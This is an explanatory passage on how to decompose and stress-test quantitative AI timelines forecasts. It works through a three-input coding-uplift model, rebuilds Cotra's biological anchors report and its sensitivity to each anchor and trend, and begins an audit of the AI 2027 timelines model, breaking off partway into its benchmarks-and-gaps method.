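# Decomposing and Stress-Testing Quantitative Forecasts of AI Timelines

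## What a timelines forecast is made of, shown on a model with three inputs

An AI timelines forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Some forecasters survey experts, some take a date from a prediction market, and some build a timelines model, a set of equations and inputs that produces a probability distribution over the date. An advantage of a model is that other people can check its equations and inputs. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that such models increasingly shape expectations about AI and investment in it. They want the models to get the same scrutiny as climate models and macroeconomic projections, with challenges to their core assumptions, published sensitivity analyses (measurements of how much a result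 changes when its inputs change) and regular comparison of predictions with outcomes.

All of that requires knowing what the parts are. They are much the same whether a model has three inputs or dozens.

### The parts

The milestone is the level of ability whose arrival date the model estimates, and its wording can change the forecast considerably. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers that asked about two similar-sounding milestones. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for full automation of labour.

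Recent models mostly forecast narrower milestones. An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI so useful for coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AC is the main milestone in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026 by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead. They work at the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario AI 2027. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is a harder milestone. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) defines it as roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is harder still.

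Definitions also change between versions of a model. The coding milestone in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* was the Superhuman Coder (SC), an AI that does the job of the best human coder on AI research tasks, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Lifland considers SC somewhat stronger than AC, so a date forecast for SC in 2025 is not directly comparable to one forecast for AC in 2026.

Inputs are the quantities that go into the equations, and two of them appear in nearly every model. One is effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company doubles its training computation, and its researchers also find methods that reach the same ability with half as much computation, effective compute grows fourfold. Every figure for effective compute depends on a separate measure of capability, because researchers need one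 to tell whether two methods reach the same ability.

Time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates it from software tasks graded by how long a human expert would need. The horizon is much shorter at the higher success rate. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Estimates for strong models are also noisy, because METR has few very long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the next version, Opus 4.6, a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

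The inputs to a forecast can be measurements, extrapolations or judgments, and time horizon supplies an example of each. The horizon of a released model is a rough measurement. The rate at which horizons will lengthen next year is an extrapolation from past measurements. The horizon that would be enough for an Automated Coder is a judgment, since nobody has an Automated Coder to measure. A forecast usually combines all three, and the result doesn't show which kind it depends on most.

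Forecasters who are unsure of an input give it a distribution instead of one value. They usually combine these distributions into a single distribution of dates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for every input at random from its distribution, runs the equations, records the resulting date, and repeats this thousands of times. The model's probability that the milestone arrives by 2030 is the share of runs in which it does. Forecasters can also easily add ad hoc adjustments to the runs. Halstead's forecast for the time from AC to TED-AI caps that time in each run at two years, five years, ten years or no limit, chosen at random, because the equations leave out the automation of hardware research. Each run also has a 25% chance of getting a minimum of six months, to allow for bottlenecks that nobody has thought to model.

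The equations determine how the inputs combine. Their form is a structural assumption, such as that a quantity grows exponentially or that progress depends only on effective compute. Drawing new inputs a million times does not change that assumption.

A forecast also depends on conditions, which forecasters sometimes leave unstated. In August, the AI Futures Project specified that its dates assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, for example without governments stepping in to slow it down. Its earlier supplementary material had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters were assuming there would be none. For a while, readers were therefore comparing curves based on different assumptions. The November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. A reader who expects one would expect later dates than those published, but the model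 doesn't estimate how much later.

The last part sits outside the model. Forecasters look at what the simulation gives them and adjust it by hand. Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. This struck Halstead as too confident, and he cut the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland pushes his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model that nobody has found yet. After these adjustments, the dates by which Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AC at 10%, 50% and 90% were:

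| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three use the same model and evidence. They nearly agree on the earliest plausible date but differ by forty years on the latest, so most of their disagreement is about the slow scenarios.

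### Three inputs and one equation

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced the full model behind these dates, which has many inputs and needs a computer to run. The model originally used time horizon to set the effective compute that AC requires. By August, AI Futures Project saw two large weaknesses in this approach. Nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how sharply the trend will bend upward. The group therefore looked for other measures and came to favour coding uplift.

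Coding uplift is the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, and 2x means that engineers get through their work twice as fast. The part that AI contributes is therefore the uplift minus one. Lifland and colleagues explain their approach with a stripped-down model in which this quantity doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Write U_now for the uplift today, U_end for the uplift at AC, and d for the doubling time in months. The time left, T, is the number of doublings still needed multiplied by the length of each:

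T = d × log₂((U_end − 1) / (U_now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median values are an uplift of 2x now, a doubling time of 5 months, and 20x needed for AC. The doubling time applies to uplift minus one, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings, which is a little over 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, AC would arrive in May 2028. Uplift would reach 3x in January 2027, 5x in June, 9x in November and 17x in April 2028, then take about another month to reach 20x.

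This is half a year later than the November 2027 median in Kokotajlo's finished forecast. That forecast also uses the full model, in which the doubling time shrinks as automation spreads, along with two other methods of estimating when AC will arrive and his own adjustments.

### Where the three numbers come from

None of the three inputs is simply a measurement, though measurements stand behind two of them.

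Of the three inputs, present uplift comes closest to being measured. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a floor, and takes it from a randomised experiment. METR (2026) paid 57 experienced open-source developers $50 an hour to work on their own projects, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each of more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who had taken part in an earlier round needed 18% less time per task, and the newcomers needed 4% less, which are speed-ups of about 1.2x and 1.04x. Both confidence intervals extend to tasks taking 9% longer with AI, so these data alone do not rule out that the tools slowed people down.

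METR nonetheless thinks the true effect is probably larger than the estimates, because the experiment missed some developers and tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and other people declined to join for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The estimates also come from open-source maintainers using tools mostly from late 2025, whereas the model's input is meant to describe engineers inside a leading AI company in August 2026.

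The high figures come from staff surveys at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In April 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the technical document that accompanies the model's release) that technical staff put their productivity at about four times what it would be without AI. This figure was the geometric mean of widely spread answers based on people's impressions, and its meaning isn't obvious. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one precise reading, under which 4x is a very strong claim: the company would be just as happy if it had no AI but its technical employees did four hours of work in every hour.

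Kokotajlo also had a private estimate from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that fell between the floor and the survey. It was 1.7x for AI research and development labour as a whole, and the figure for coding alone is presumably higher. Kokotajlo's 2x is his judgment of where the true value lies in this range.

The doubling time starts from two of those staff surveys. Uplift went from 1.25x in September 2025 to 4x in April 2026, so uplift minus one went from 0.25 to 3, a twelvefold rise in seven months. That is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. Lifland and colleagues then make a correction. Mythos Preview was better than the long-run trend in Anthropic's benchmark scores would have led anyone to expect by April, so they count it as if it had come out when the old trend would have reached its level. The seven months become about a year, and the doubling time about 3.5 months. (METR's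 November report on Anthropic, which found that the company's faster progress had continued, makes this correction look too cautious in hindsight.)

Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. This inflates the estimated gain, but it doesn't affect the growth rate, or therefore the doubling time, unless the exaggeration has itself grown between surveys. If people always report twice the true gain, the error cancels when one survey is divided by the other.

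A less visible problem is that the calculation averages the two surveys differently. For the first, described in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, seven researchers each spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work. Six quantified their gains, at 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%. The calculation's starting point of 1.25x is the median of these, but the 4x at the other end is a geometric mean. Using a geometric mean at both ends raises the starting point to about 1.35x, cuts the number of doublings to 3.1 and lengthens the corrected doubling time from 3.5 months to about 4. Kokotajlo's own median is longer still, at 5 months, partly because he defers to Lifland and Greenblatt, whose subjective sense is that uplift grows more slowly.

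The third input, the uplift that corresponds to AC, is entirely a judgment. The full model implies 32x in its median run. Lifland and colleagues lower this to 20x because the full model ignores that AI can do coding work in less efficient ways than humans would. One reader of the AI Futures Project post questioned whether such a threshold makes sense, since uplift describes how much faster human engineers work, while AC describes AI working without them. If some essential step still needs a person, a company could have an enormous uplift and still be unable to let anyone go.

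The full model deals with this by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do keeps rising until no such step remains. That assumption is plausible, but the three-input version builds it into the number 20 without stating it.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest sensitivity analysis holds two inputs at Kokotajlo's medians and moves the third.

| What changes | Doublings needed | Months from August 2026 | AC arrives |
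|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (2x now, 5 months, 20x needed) | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Requirement of 32x | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |

The uplift required for AC has the weakest evidence of the three inputs, but it also affects the forecast least. It sits inside a logarithm, so doubling the required gain from 19 to 38 adds only one doubling time, or five months. Even a requirement of 100x gives a forecast of only about 33 months. This is a point in favour of uplift over time horizon, where guesses about the level needed for AC vary much more widely. It doesn't answer the reader's objection, though. If no level of uplift is enough for AC, the formula uses the wrong endpoint, and small changes to the required uplift don't test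 for that.

The doubling time works differently because the wait is proportional to it. A 40% longer doubling time makes the wait 40% longer, about 30 months instead of 21.

The forecast is most sensitive to present uplift when that uplift is low. Raising it from 1.04x to 1.2x, the two results of METR's experiment, brings AC nearly a year closer, while raising it from 2x to 4x brings AC only eight months closer. This is because the date depends on the ratio between gains, and a gain of 20% is five times a gain of 4%. At an uplift of exactly 1x, which METR's confidence intervals include, the formula gives no date because there is no gain to double. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's newest internal model put their own uplift at around 12x in informal polls. With that figure and Kokotajlo's medians for the other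 two inputs, the formula puts AC about four months away. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded those polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a faster individual does not mean an equally faster company.

Changing one input at a time understates the spread, since several can be wrong at once. Suppose, for illustration, that the doubling time is equally likely to be 3.5, 5 or 7 months, and present uplift is equally likely to be 1.5x, 2x or 3x. The nine combinations give waits of about 11, 15, 16, 18, 21, 23, 26, 30 and 37 months. The middle value is still 21 months, but the longest wait is about 15 months above it and the shortest only 10 below. Multiplying uncertain quantities tends to produce this lopsided shape, which is one reason published timelines have long late tails. A Monte Carlo simulation combines the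 inputs in the same way, but draws their values at random from smooth distributions.

The nine combinations also ignore a link between the two inputs, which both rely on Anthropic's surveys. Someone who trusts those surveys enough to accept the 3.5-month doubling time has reason to accept the 4x as well, and together they give about nine months, earlier than any row of the table. Distrusting the surveys removes the main evidence for both numbers. A simulation that draws each input separately will too rarely draw two values that both imply an early date or both imply a late one, so it will produce too few very early and very late dates.

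### The exponential itself

Every figure so far is based on the assumption that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Lifland and colleagues call this a reasonable default for many AI metrics, but expect the real curve to look exponential for some time and then steepen as AC approaches. Kokotajlo's 21 months would become 18 if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and 29 if each took 20% longer.

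The forecast also depends on which quantity is assumed to grow exponentially. If uplift itself doubles steadily, instead of uplift minus one, the same two surveys, with the same correction for Mythos Preview, give a doubling time of about 7.5 months. Going from 2x to 20x then takes about 25 months, compared with 15 months using uplift minus one. The two survey results are not enough to determine which version is right, because a curve of either kind passes through both points. Subtracting one is reasonable, though not empirically established, because AI that contributes nothing leaves an uplift of 1x, and it is the contribution that grows.

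Other measures of progress have the same problem, and some have it worse. In the version of the AI Futures Model that relied on time horizon, a single input controlled how sharply the trend bent upward. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this input alone could move AC from 2028 to 2049. The three-input model has no input for the shape of the curve, so a sensitivity analysis can't vary it, and the results look steadier than they are.

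The forecast depends heavily on whether uplift grows exponentially or linearly. If uplift starts at 2x and grows at the speed that Kokotajlo's medians imply for today, without accelerating, it reaches 20x after about 130 months, in 2037. Five months from the start, uplift is 2.7x with linear growth and 3x with exponential growth. That difference is smaller than the range of answers in the September 2025 survey, where six colleagues testing the same model gave values from 1.15x to 2x.

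## Rebuilding a forecast from its documents: Cotra's biological anchors report

The three-input model fits on one line, but most timelines forecasts are long documents with equations spread over chapters, appendices and spreadsheets. To test one, a reader first has to rebuild it by tracing the published date back to the quantities behind it, writing down how they combine, and checking that the published inputs give the published results. If they don't, either the reader has misread a step or the document contains a mistake.

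Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, written at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, is a good case to practise on. It is a draft in four long documents, with spreadsheets and code attached. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. This is a much higher bar than an Automated Coder, so Cotra's median of 2050 is not directly comparable to the dates that Lifland and colleagues give. Even so, 2050 looks late to most people who now make such forecasts, and several have gone back to the report to find out why.

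### From a brain to a date

Cotra first estimates how many FLOP (single arithmetic operations) it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. She then estimates the year in which a company or government could pay for that much computation.

Three trends matter for the second half. Hardware gets cheaper, better algorithms reach the same result with less computation, and companies spend more on their largest training runs. Rohin Shah, summarising the report in the Alignment Newsletter, explains how they combine. A transformative model becomes affordable in the first year in which

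FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms ÷ algorithmic improvement since 2020 ≤ FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on one training run

The left side is a probability distribution, and the right side is one number for each year. The probability for a given year is the share of the distribution that lies below that year's number.

Most of the report is about the first half, and Cotra's main estimate starts from the human brain. The brain does the equivalent of perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, with a median of 10¹⁵. Cotra multiplies the median by ten, mainly on the view that 2020 algorithms were less efficient than brains, and gets 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second the model runs at human speed. A neural network doing that much work would have around 3×10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger networks need more training examples, and Cotra assumes that the number of examples grows as the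 number of parameters to the power 0.8, which gives about 10¹³.

The remaining quantity is the effective horizon length, roughly how long the model has to act before it gets one useful piece of feedback. For predicting the next word of a text this is about a second, while for learning to run a research project it could be months or years. The requirement is then

training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

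Cotra calls horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and splits it into short, medium and long ranges, with medians of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and about a year.

Three other anchors replace parts of this calculation. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra takes the computation a brain does from birth to age 32, about 10²⁴ FLOP, and multiplies it by 1,000, partly because AI models need far more examples than children do. The evolution anchor is the computation done by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10²⁵ FLOP per second for 10¹⁶ seconds. The genome anchor keeps the brain's computing speed and a long horizon, but sets the model's parameter count to the number of bytes in the human genome, only about 750 million.

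| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3×10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | no estimate | 10% |

Each weight is Cotra's probability that the anchor describes the cheapest approach that would work. The lifetime anchor's median was 10²⁷ before Cotra cut the probability of very low requirements. She reasoned that companies could already have afforded to meet those requirements and would have built TAI. For the last row, she assumes TAI does not arrive this century.

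*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that together these give a median of 2052 and a 46% chance that the computation is affordable by 2050. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. She thought the reasons to expect TAI later than the model's date, such as a shortage of suitable training data, roughly cancelled the reasons to expect it earlier, such as cheaper approaches that the anchors leave out.

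Rebuilding the table reveals two discrepancies. Multiplying the medians for the medium horizon (10¹⁶ FLOP per second, 32,000 seconds, 10¹³ examples) gives about 3×10³³, a tenth of the published figure. Shah noticed the same gap and suspected it arose because Cotra combined whole distributions, not medians. The second discrepancy is in the long horizon, which the draft says runs from 8.8 hours to 32 years with a median of one year. If that range were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, its median would be about two months. Shah's summary starts the range at a million seconds (about 12 days), which does give a median of one year, so the 8.8 hours is probably a slip.

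Neither discrepancy affects the forecast much, but secondhand accounts can be further off. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure.

### The medium horizon, worked through

The medium-horizon network carries the most weight. To find when it becomes affordable, it helps to see first how things stand in 2040.

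Cotra estimates that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, based on renting a V100, an Nvidia chip, for about $1 an hour and using a third of its capacity. She forecasts that this amount will double every 2.5 years. After eight doublings, a dollar would buy about 2.6×10¹⁹ FLOP in 2040.

Cotra expects the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and the cost to double every two years until 2040, when it would be about $180 billion. That would buy 4.6×10³⁰ FLOP.

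Cotra assumes that better algorithms halve the compute requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. With a halving time of 2.5 years, the requirement falls 256-fold by 2040, from 3×10³⁴ to 1.2×10³² FLOP.

The largest run in 2040 is therefore still too small by a factor of 25. Cotra caps spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. If spending after 2040 therefore grows only as fast as that economy, at 3% a year, nearly all further progress comes from better hardware and algorithms, and the gap closes in about five and a half years, in 2045.

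A halving time of 2 years gives 2043, and 3.5 years gives 2050. Cotra's spreadsheet should give somewhat later dates because its trends level off gradually.

### Setting an anchor's weight to zero

The published probabilities let us estimate roughly how much the date depends on any one anchor. Suppose we remove the evolution anchor and increase the other weights proportionally to make up the difference. Almost none of that anchor's probability falls before 2050, so the chance of TAI by then rises by about a ninth. The median moves from 2052 to about 2050, the year in which the old curve reached 45%.

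Dropping the lifetime anchor instead moves the median later, but only by a few years at most, because it has a weight of only 5%. The short-horizon network matters more because it has a weight of 20% and most of its probability falls early. Without it, the median moves to the year when the original curve reaches nearly 60%, in the late 2050s or the 2060s.

Dropping several anchors at once can change the forecast less than dropping one. According to Alexander, removing everything except the medium-horizon network barely changes the model's estimates. The removed weight is balanced, with 35% on anchors that require less compute and 35% on anchors that require more or on no anchor. Shah dropped the genome anchor, moved weight from long horizons to shorter ones, assumed lower spending, and got a median of about 2055.

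The results change much more when all the inputs move in the same direction. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the chance of TAI by 2036 as 2% under Cotra's conservative settings, 18% under her best-guess settings and 45% under her aggressive settings.

### Which inputs were measured

| Input | Cotra's value | Basis | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price, 2020 | 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar | Rental price of a V100 chip, with a third of its capacity assumed to be used | Rough measurement |
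| Hardware trend | Doubles every 2.5 years | Past prices, expected chip improvements | Extrapolation |
| Spending | $1 billion in 2025, doubling every 2 years to 2040 | Company cash reserves, the Manhattan and Apollo projects | Judgment |
| Algorithmic progress | Halves every 2 to 3.5 years | One main measurement, adjusted | Judgment |
| Brain computation | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | Number and firing rate of synapses | Estimate, uncertain a thousandfold |
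| Brain-to-model adjustment | Ten times the brain | Comparisons of natural and artificial machines | Judgment |
| Growth of data with model size | Power of 0.8 | Published results from 0.37 to 1.39 | Judgment between measurements |
| Horizon length | 1 second to 32 years | Arguments about what TAI must learn | Judgment |
| Weights on the anchors | As above | Plausibility of each anchor | Judgment |

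Cotra wrote that the weights depend on intuitions that differ from person to person, and she published a template so that readers could enter their own numbers.

She was also frank about how little work had gone into some of them. In a passage Hadshar quotes from the fourth part of the report, Cotra says that of the model's four main components she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra used a longer halving time of 2 to 3.5 years, reasoning that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody can yet measure progress on training TAI.

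Cotra's strongest warning was about the hardware price forecasts, which she thought were the estimates "most likely to be knowably mistaken" because industry experts publish detailed forecasts that she had not read.

### Whether the anchors are evidence about dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, objected to the whole method. In his view, the amount of computation that biology used carries no information about when AI will arrive, because that depends on algorithms nobody has found yet. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) paraphrases him as complaining that people keep producing biologically inspired estimates, and that two years before the end of the world there will be another one showing that AI is 30 years away. Cotra tried to show in the report that her method would also have pointed to around 2050 if someone had used it in earlier years,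 which answers the charge that the date keeps receding but doesn't establish that the date is right.

David Schneider-Joseph made a more specific version of the objection, which Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra compared human designs with natural ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, to judge how much worse 2020 algorithms were than brains. Most of those comparisons are unrelated to the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Shah instead assumes in his summary that an earlier analysis would have found a larger gap.

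This disagreement affects the forecast date. If the estimate isn't tied to 2020, it is unclear from which year to count algorithmic improvements. Counting them from 2000 would make the medium-horizon network affordable in about 2037, and counting them from 2040 would delay that to about 2055.

*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) takes Yudkowsky's side and adds an argument about averaging. Averaging helps when several methods measure the same thing with independent errors, and it can help when someone is unsure which of several sensible hypotheses is true. It doesn't help when the process that produces the hypotheses is no longer connected to the facts of the subject. The essay's example is the evolution anchor, where most of the computation comes from nematodes, even though what happens inside a nematode has little to do with how humans evolved. Cotra's way of combining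 anchors was already David Roodman's main criticism in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, his April 2020 review of the draft.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique attacks assumptions the report doesn't make about how TAI will be developed and how closely the computation estimates determine the date. He also argued in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method is useful for setting limits on AI timelines, and he thought Cotra mostly agreed.

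Including nematodes is less of a problem when the estimate is read as an upper limit. If natural selection produced human intelligence with 10⁴¹ FLOP, engineers with the same amount could probably do it too, and counting irrelevant worms only makes the limit looser. Cotra estimated about a 90% chance that this much computation or less would be enough.

But this is an upper limit on the requirement, so it only helps to rule out late dates. The report had no comparable argument against early ones. Its best-guess inputs gave TAI about an 8% chance by 2030, and that number came from weights and trends set by judgment. Yudkowsky argued, without needing any anchors, that either deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra expected or researchers looking for something better would find it before the 2050s. Alexander, who otherwise defends much of the report, thinks this reasoning was basically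 right and that deep learning did succeed sooner than Cotra expected.

They also disagree about whether a new paradigm has appeared. The essay against Alexander points to test-time compute, the computation a model uses to reason before it answers. It cites an estimate that GPT-5 took about 5×10²⁵ FLOP to train, only two and a half times as much as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander sees the change as a kink in the trend, too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude. He may be right that it matters little to the forecast date, but the report's equations count only training computation. They can include improvements from longer reasoning only as algorithmic progress, which doesn't quite describe those improvements.

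### Which input was most wrong

Since TAI hasn't arrived, nobody can measure the error in the date, or in the 2020 requirement. The three trends are easier to check.

Cotra predicted the amount of computation in the largest training runs well. Her inputs imply spending of $1 billion at 4×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025, or 4×10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4.5, released that year, used more than 10²⁶. The research group Epoch AI estimated that it cost $400 million, less than Cotra expected. Her forecast for the price of computation is harder to judge. In 2022 she raised her 2025 figure to 3.8×10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar to allow for better chips, bulk discounts and more efficient use. GPT-4.5's computation and estimated cost imply at least 2.5×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which is compatible with her original figure.

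Algorithms improved much faster than Cotra expected. Alexander puts her forecast at 30% a year and the actual rate at 200%. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* likewise reports that better training techniques and data make models three times cheaper to develop each year.

Alexander's figures come from John Crox, who used Epoch AI's trends to update a model by Tom Davidson, whose compute-centric framework builds on Cotra's. Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, has effective compute growing about 12-fold a year, where the original version of Davidson's model assumed 2.5-fold. Cotra's own rates from 2025 onwards also multiply to about 2.5. (Alexander gives the forecasters' expectation as 3.6-fold, which is also the figure he uses for actual growth in physical computation.)

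Putting Epoch AI's trends into the medium-horizon example, one at a time, shows how much each error matters for the date.

| Input replaced | Cotra's trend | Epoch AI's trend | Medium horizon affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 2045 |
| Spending | $1 billion in 2025, then 1.4x a year | $400 million in 2025, then 2.5x a year | 2044 |
| Hardware | 1.3x a year | 1.35x to 1.6x a year | 2039 to 2044 |
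| Algorithms | 1.3x a year | 3x a year | 2032 |
| All three | 2.5x a year | About 11x a year | About 2030 |

Algorithmic progress accounts for most of the difference. By itself it moves the date 13 years, to 2032. But that date would require a total improvement of almost a millionfold, and Cotra capped the total at a hundred-thousandfold or less. With that cap, the date is about 2035.

Some of the error comes from the measurement and some from Cotra's adjustment. If she had used the 16-month halving time for image classifiers unchanged, the date would have been 2038. Lengthening it therefore added about seven years to the error, and measuring image classifiers rather than frontier models added another six. Alexander attributes those six years to the fact that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the easy gains, whereas frontier models still had a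 lot of room to improve.

Faster spending growth has little effect here because spending soon reaches the cap of 1% of GDP, but slower growth can delay the date a great deal. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to about 30 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Their median forecasts were that the largest training run in 2024 would cost $35 million and that spending would then double every 8.4 years, which implies only about $300 million in 2050. They also expected hardware prices to fall more slowly than Cotra did. Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model and got a median of about 2090, with spending as the largest cause of the difference. The date was later than Cotra's even though the superforecasters predicted faster algorithmic progress, but the question they answered on that was about image classifiers. By the time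 Hadshar published the comparison in July 2023, the largest training run had already cost more than the $35 million they forecast for 2024.

It is less certain how much of the error in Cotra's final date comes from growth rates, because her requirement may be wrong too. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox reports that those numbers only move its date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowers the requirement for full automation by almost four orders of magnitude. This change alone gives 2032, and both changes together give late 2028. Cotra's requirement could be too high in the same way, and her anchors provide no way to check.

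Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of distributions for algorithmic progress and hardware prices. Drawing the requirement at random thousands of times doesn't test either of these inputs. Alexander suggests that if they had been distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis could have identified them as crucial.

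It probably would have, but it wouldn't have supplied the right value. Besides the AlexNet study, Cotra knew of one older survey of algorithmic progress, which her adviser Paul Christiano read as showing halving times of 13 to 36 months. A distribution based on that evidence would have had its fast end at about 13 months, and a 13-month halving time makes the medium-horizon network affordable in about 2037. The rate Epoch AI found corresponds to a halving time of less than eight months.

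## Auditing the code: the AI 2027 timelines model and its critics

Rebuilding Cotra's forecast means working from long documents and spreadsheets, but the timelines model behind AI 2027 came with a program of about 300 lines. Critics could run it, change a number and see how the forecast date changed. Within months, two critics had found problems that moved one of the model's medians by more than two years.

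In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading AI company would first have a Superhuman Coder (SC). By their definition, a company has an SC when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. They used two methods, and professional forecasters at FutureSearch supplied their own numbers for the second.

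### Extending the time horizon

The simpler method extends METR's trend in time horizon until it reaches the level an SC needs. These are the inputs, with medians first and 80% intervals in brackets:

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at the start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time horizon needed for SC | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
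| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that growth is exponential | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that growth is superexponential | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that growth is subexponential | 10% | 10% |
| Time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Speed of algorithmic progress once SC exists | 8.5x (2.5x to 40x) | 5.5x (2x to 20x) |
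| Lead of internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |

In each run, the program calculates how many times the time horizon has to double. Lifland and Jurkovic measure tasks in working time, at 2,000 hours a year, so going from 15 minutes to ten years is an 80,000-fold increase, or 16.3 doublings. Reaching Jurkovic's 1.5 months takes only about ten doublings.

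If growth is exponential, every doubling takes 4.5 months, so Lifland's 16.3 doublings take 73 months. If growth is superexponential, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the total falls to 37 months. If growth is subexponential, each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before. The program then adds the time needed to make the AI fast and cheap.

These are months of progress at the 2024 rate. The program shortens them because AI increasingly helps with AI research. With that help, algorithmic progress starts at about 1.1 times its unaided speed and reaches 8.5 times by the end. Growth in computation, which supplies the other half of progress, doesn't speed up. Finally, the program subtracts the lead of internal models.

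With Lifland's medians, SC arrives around December 2026 in the superexponential case and July 2028 in the exponential one. The published median for the whole simulation, August 2027, falls between them.

### Adding up the gaps

Lifland gave more weight to the second method, benchmarks-and-gaps. It starts from the date when an AI will score 1.5 on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. That is about what the best human could score with eight hours for each task. The forecasters then estimate how many months of progress separate such an AI from an SC:

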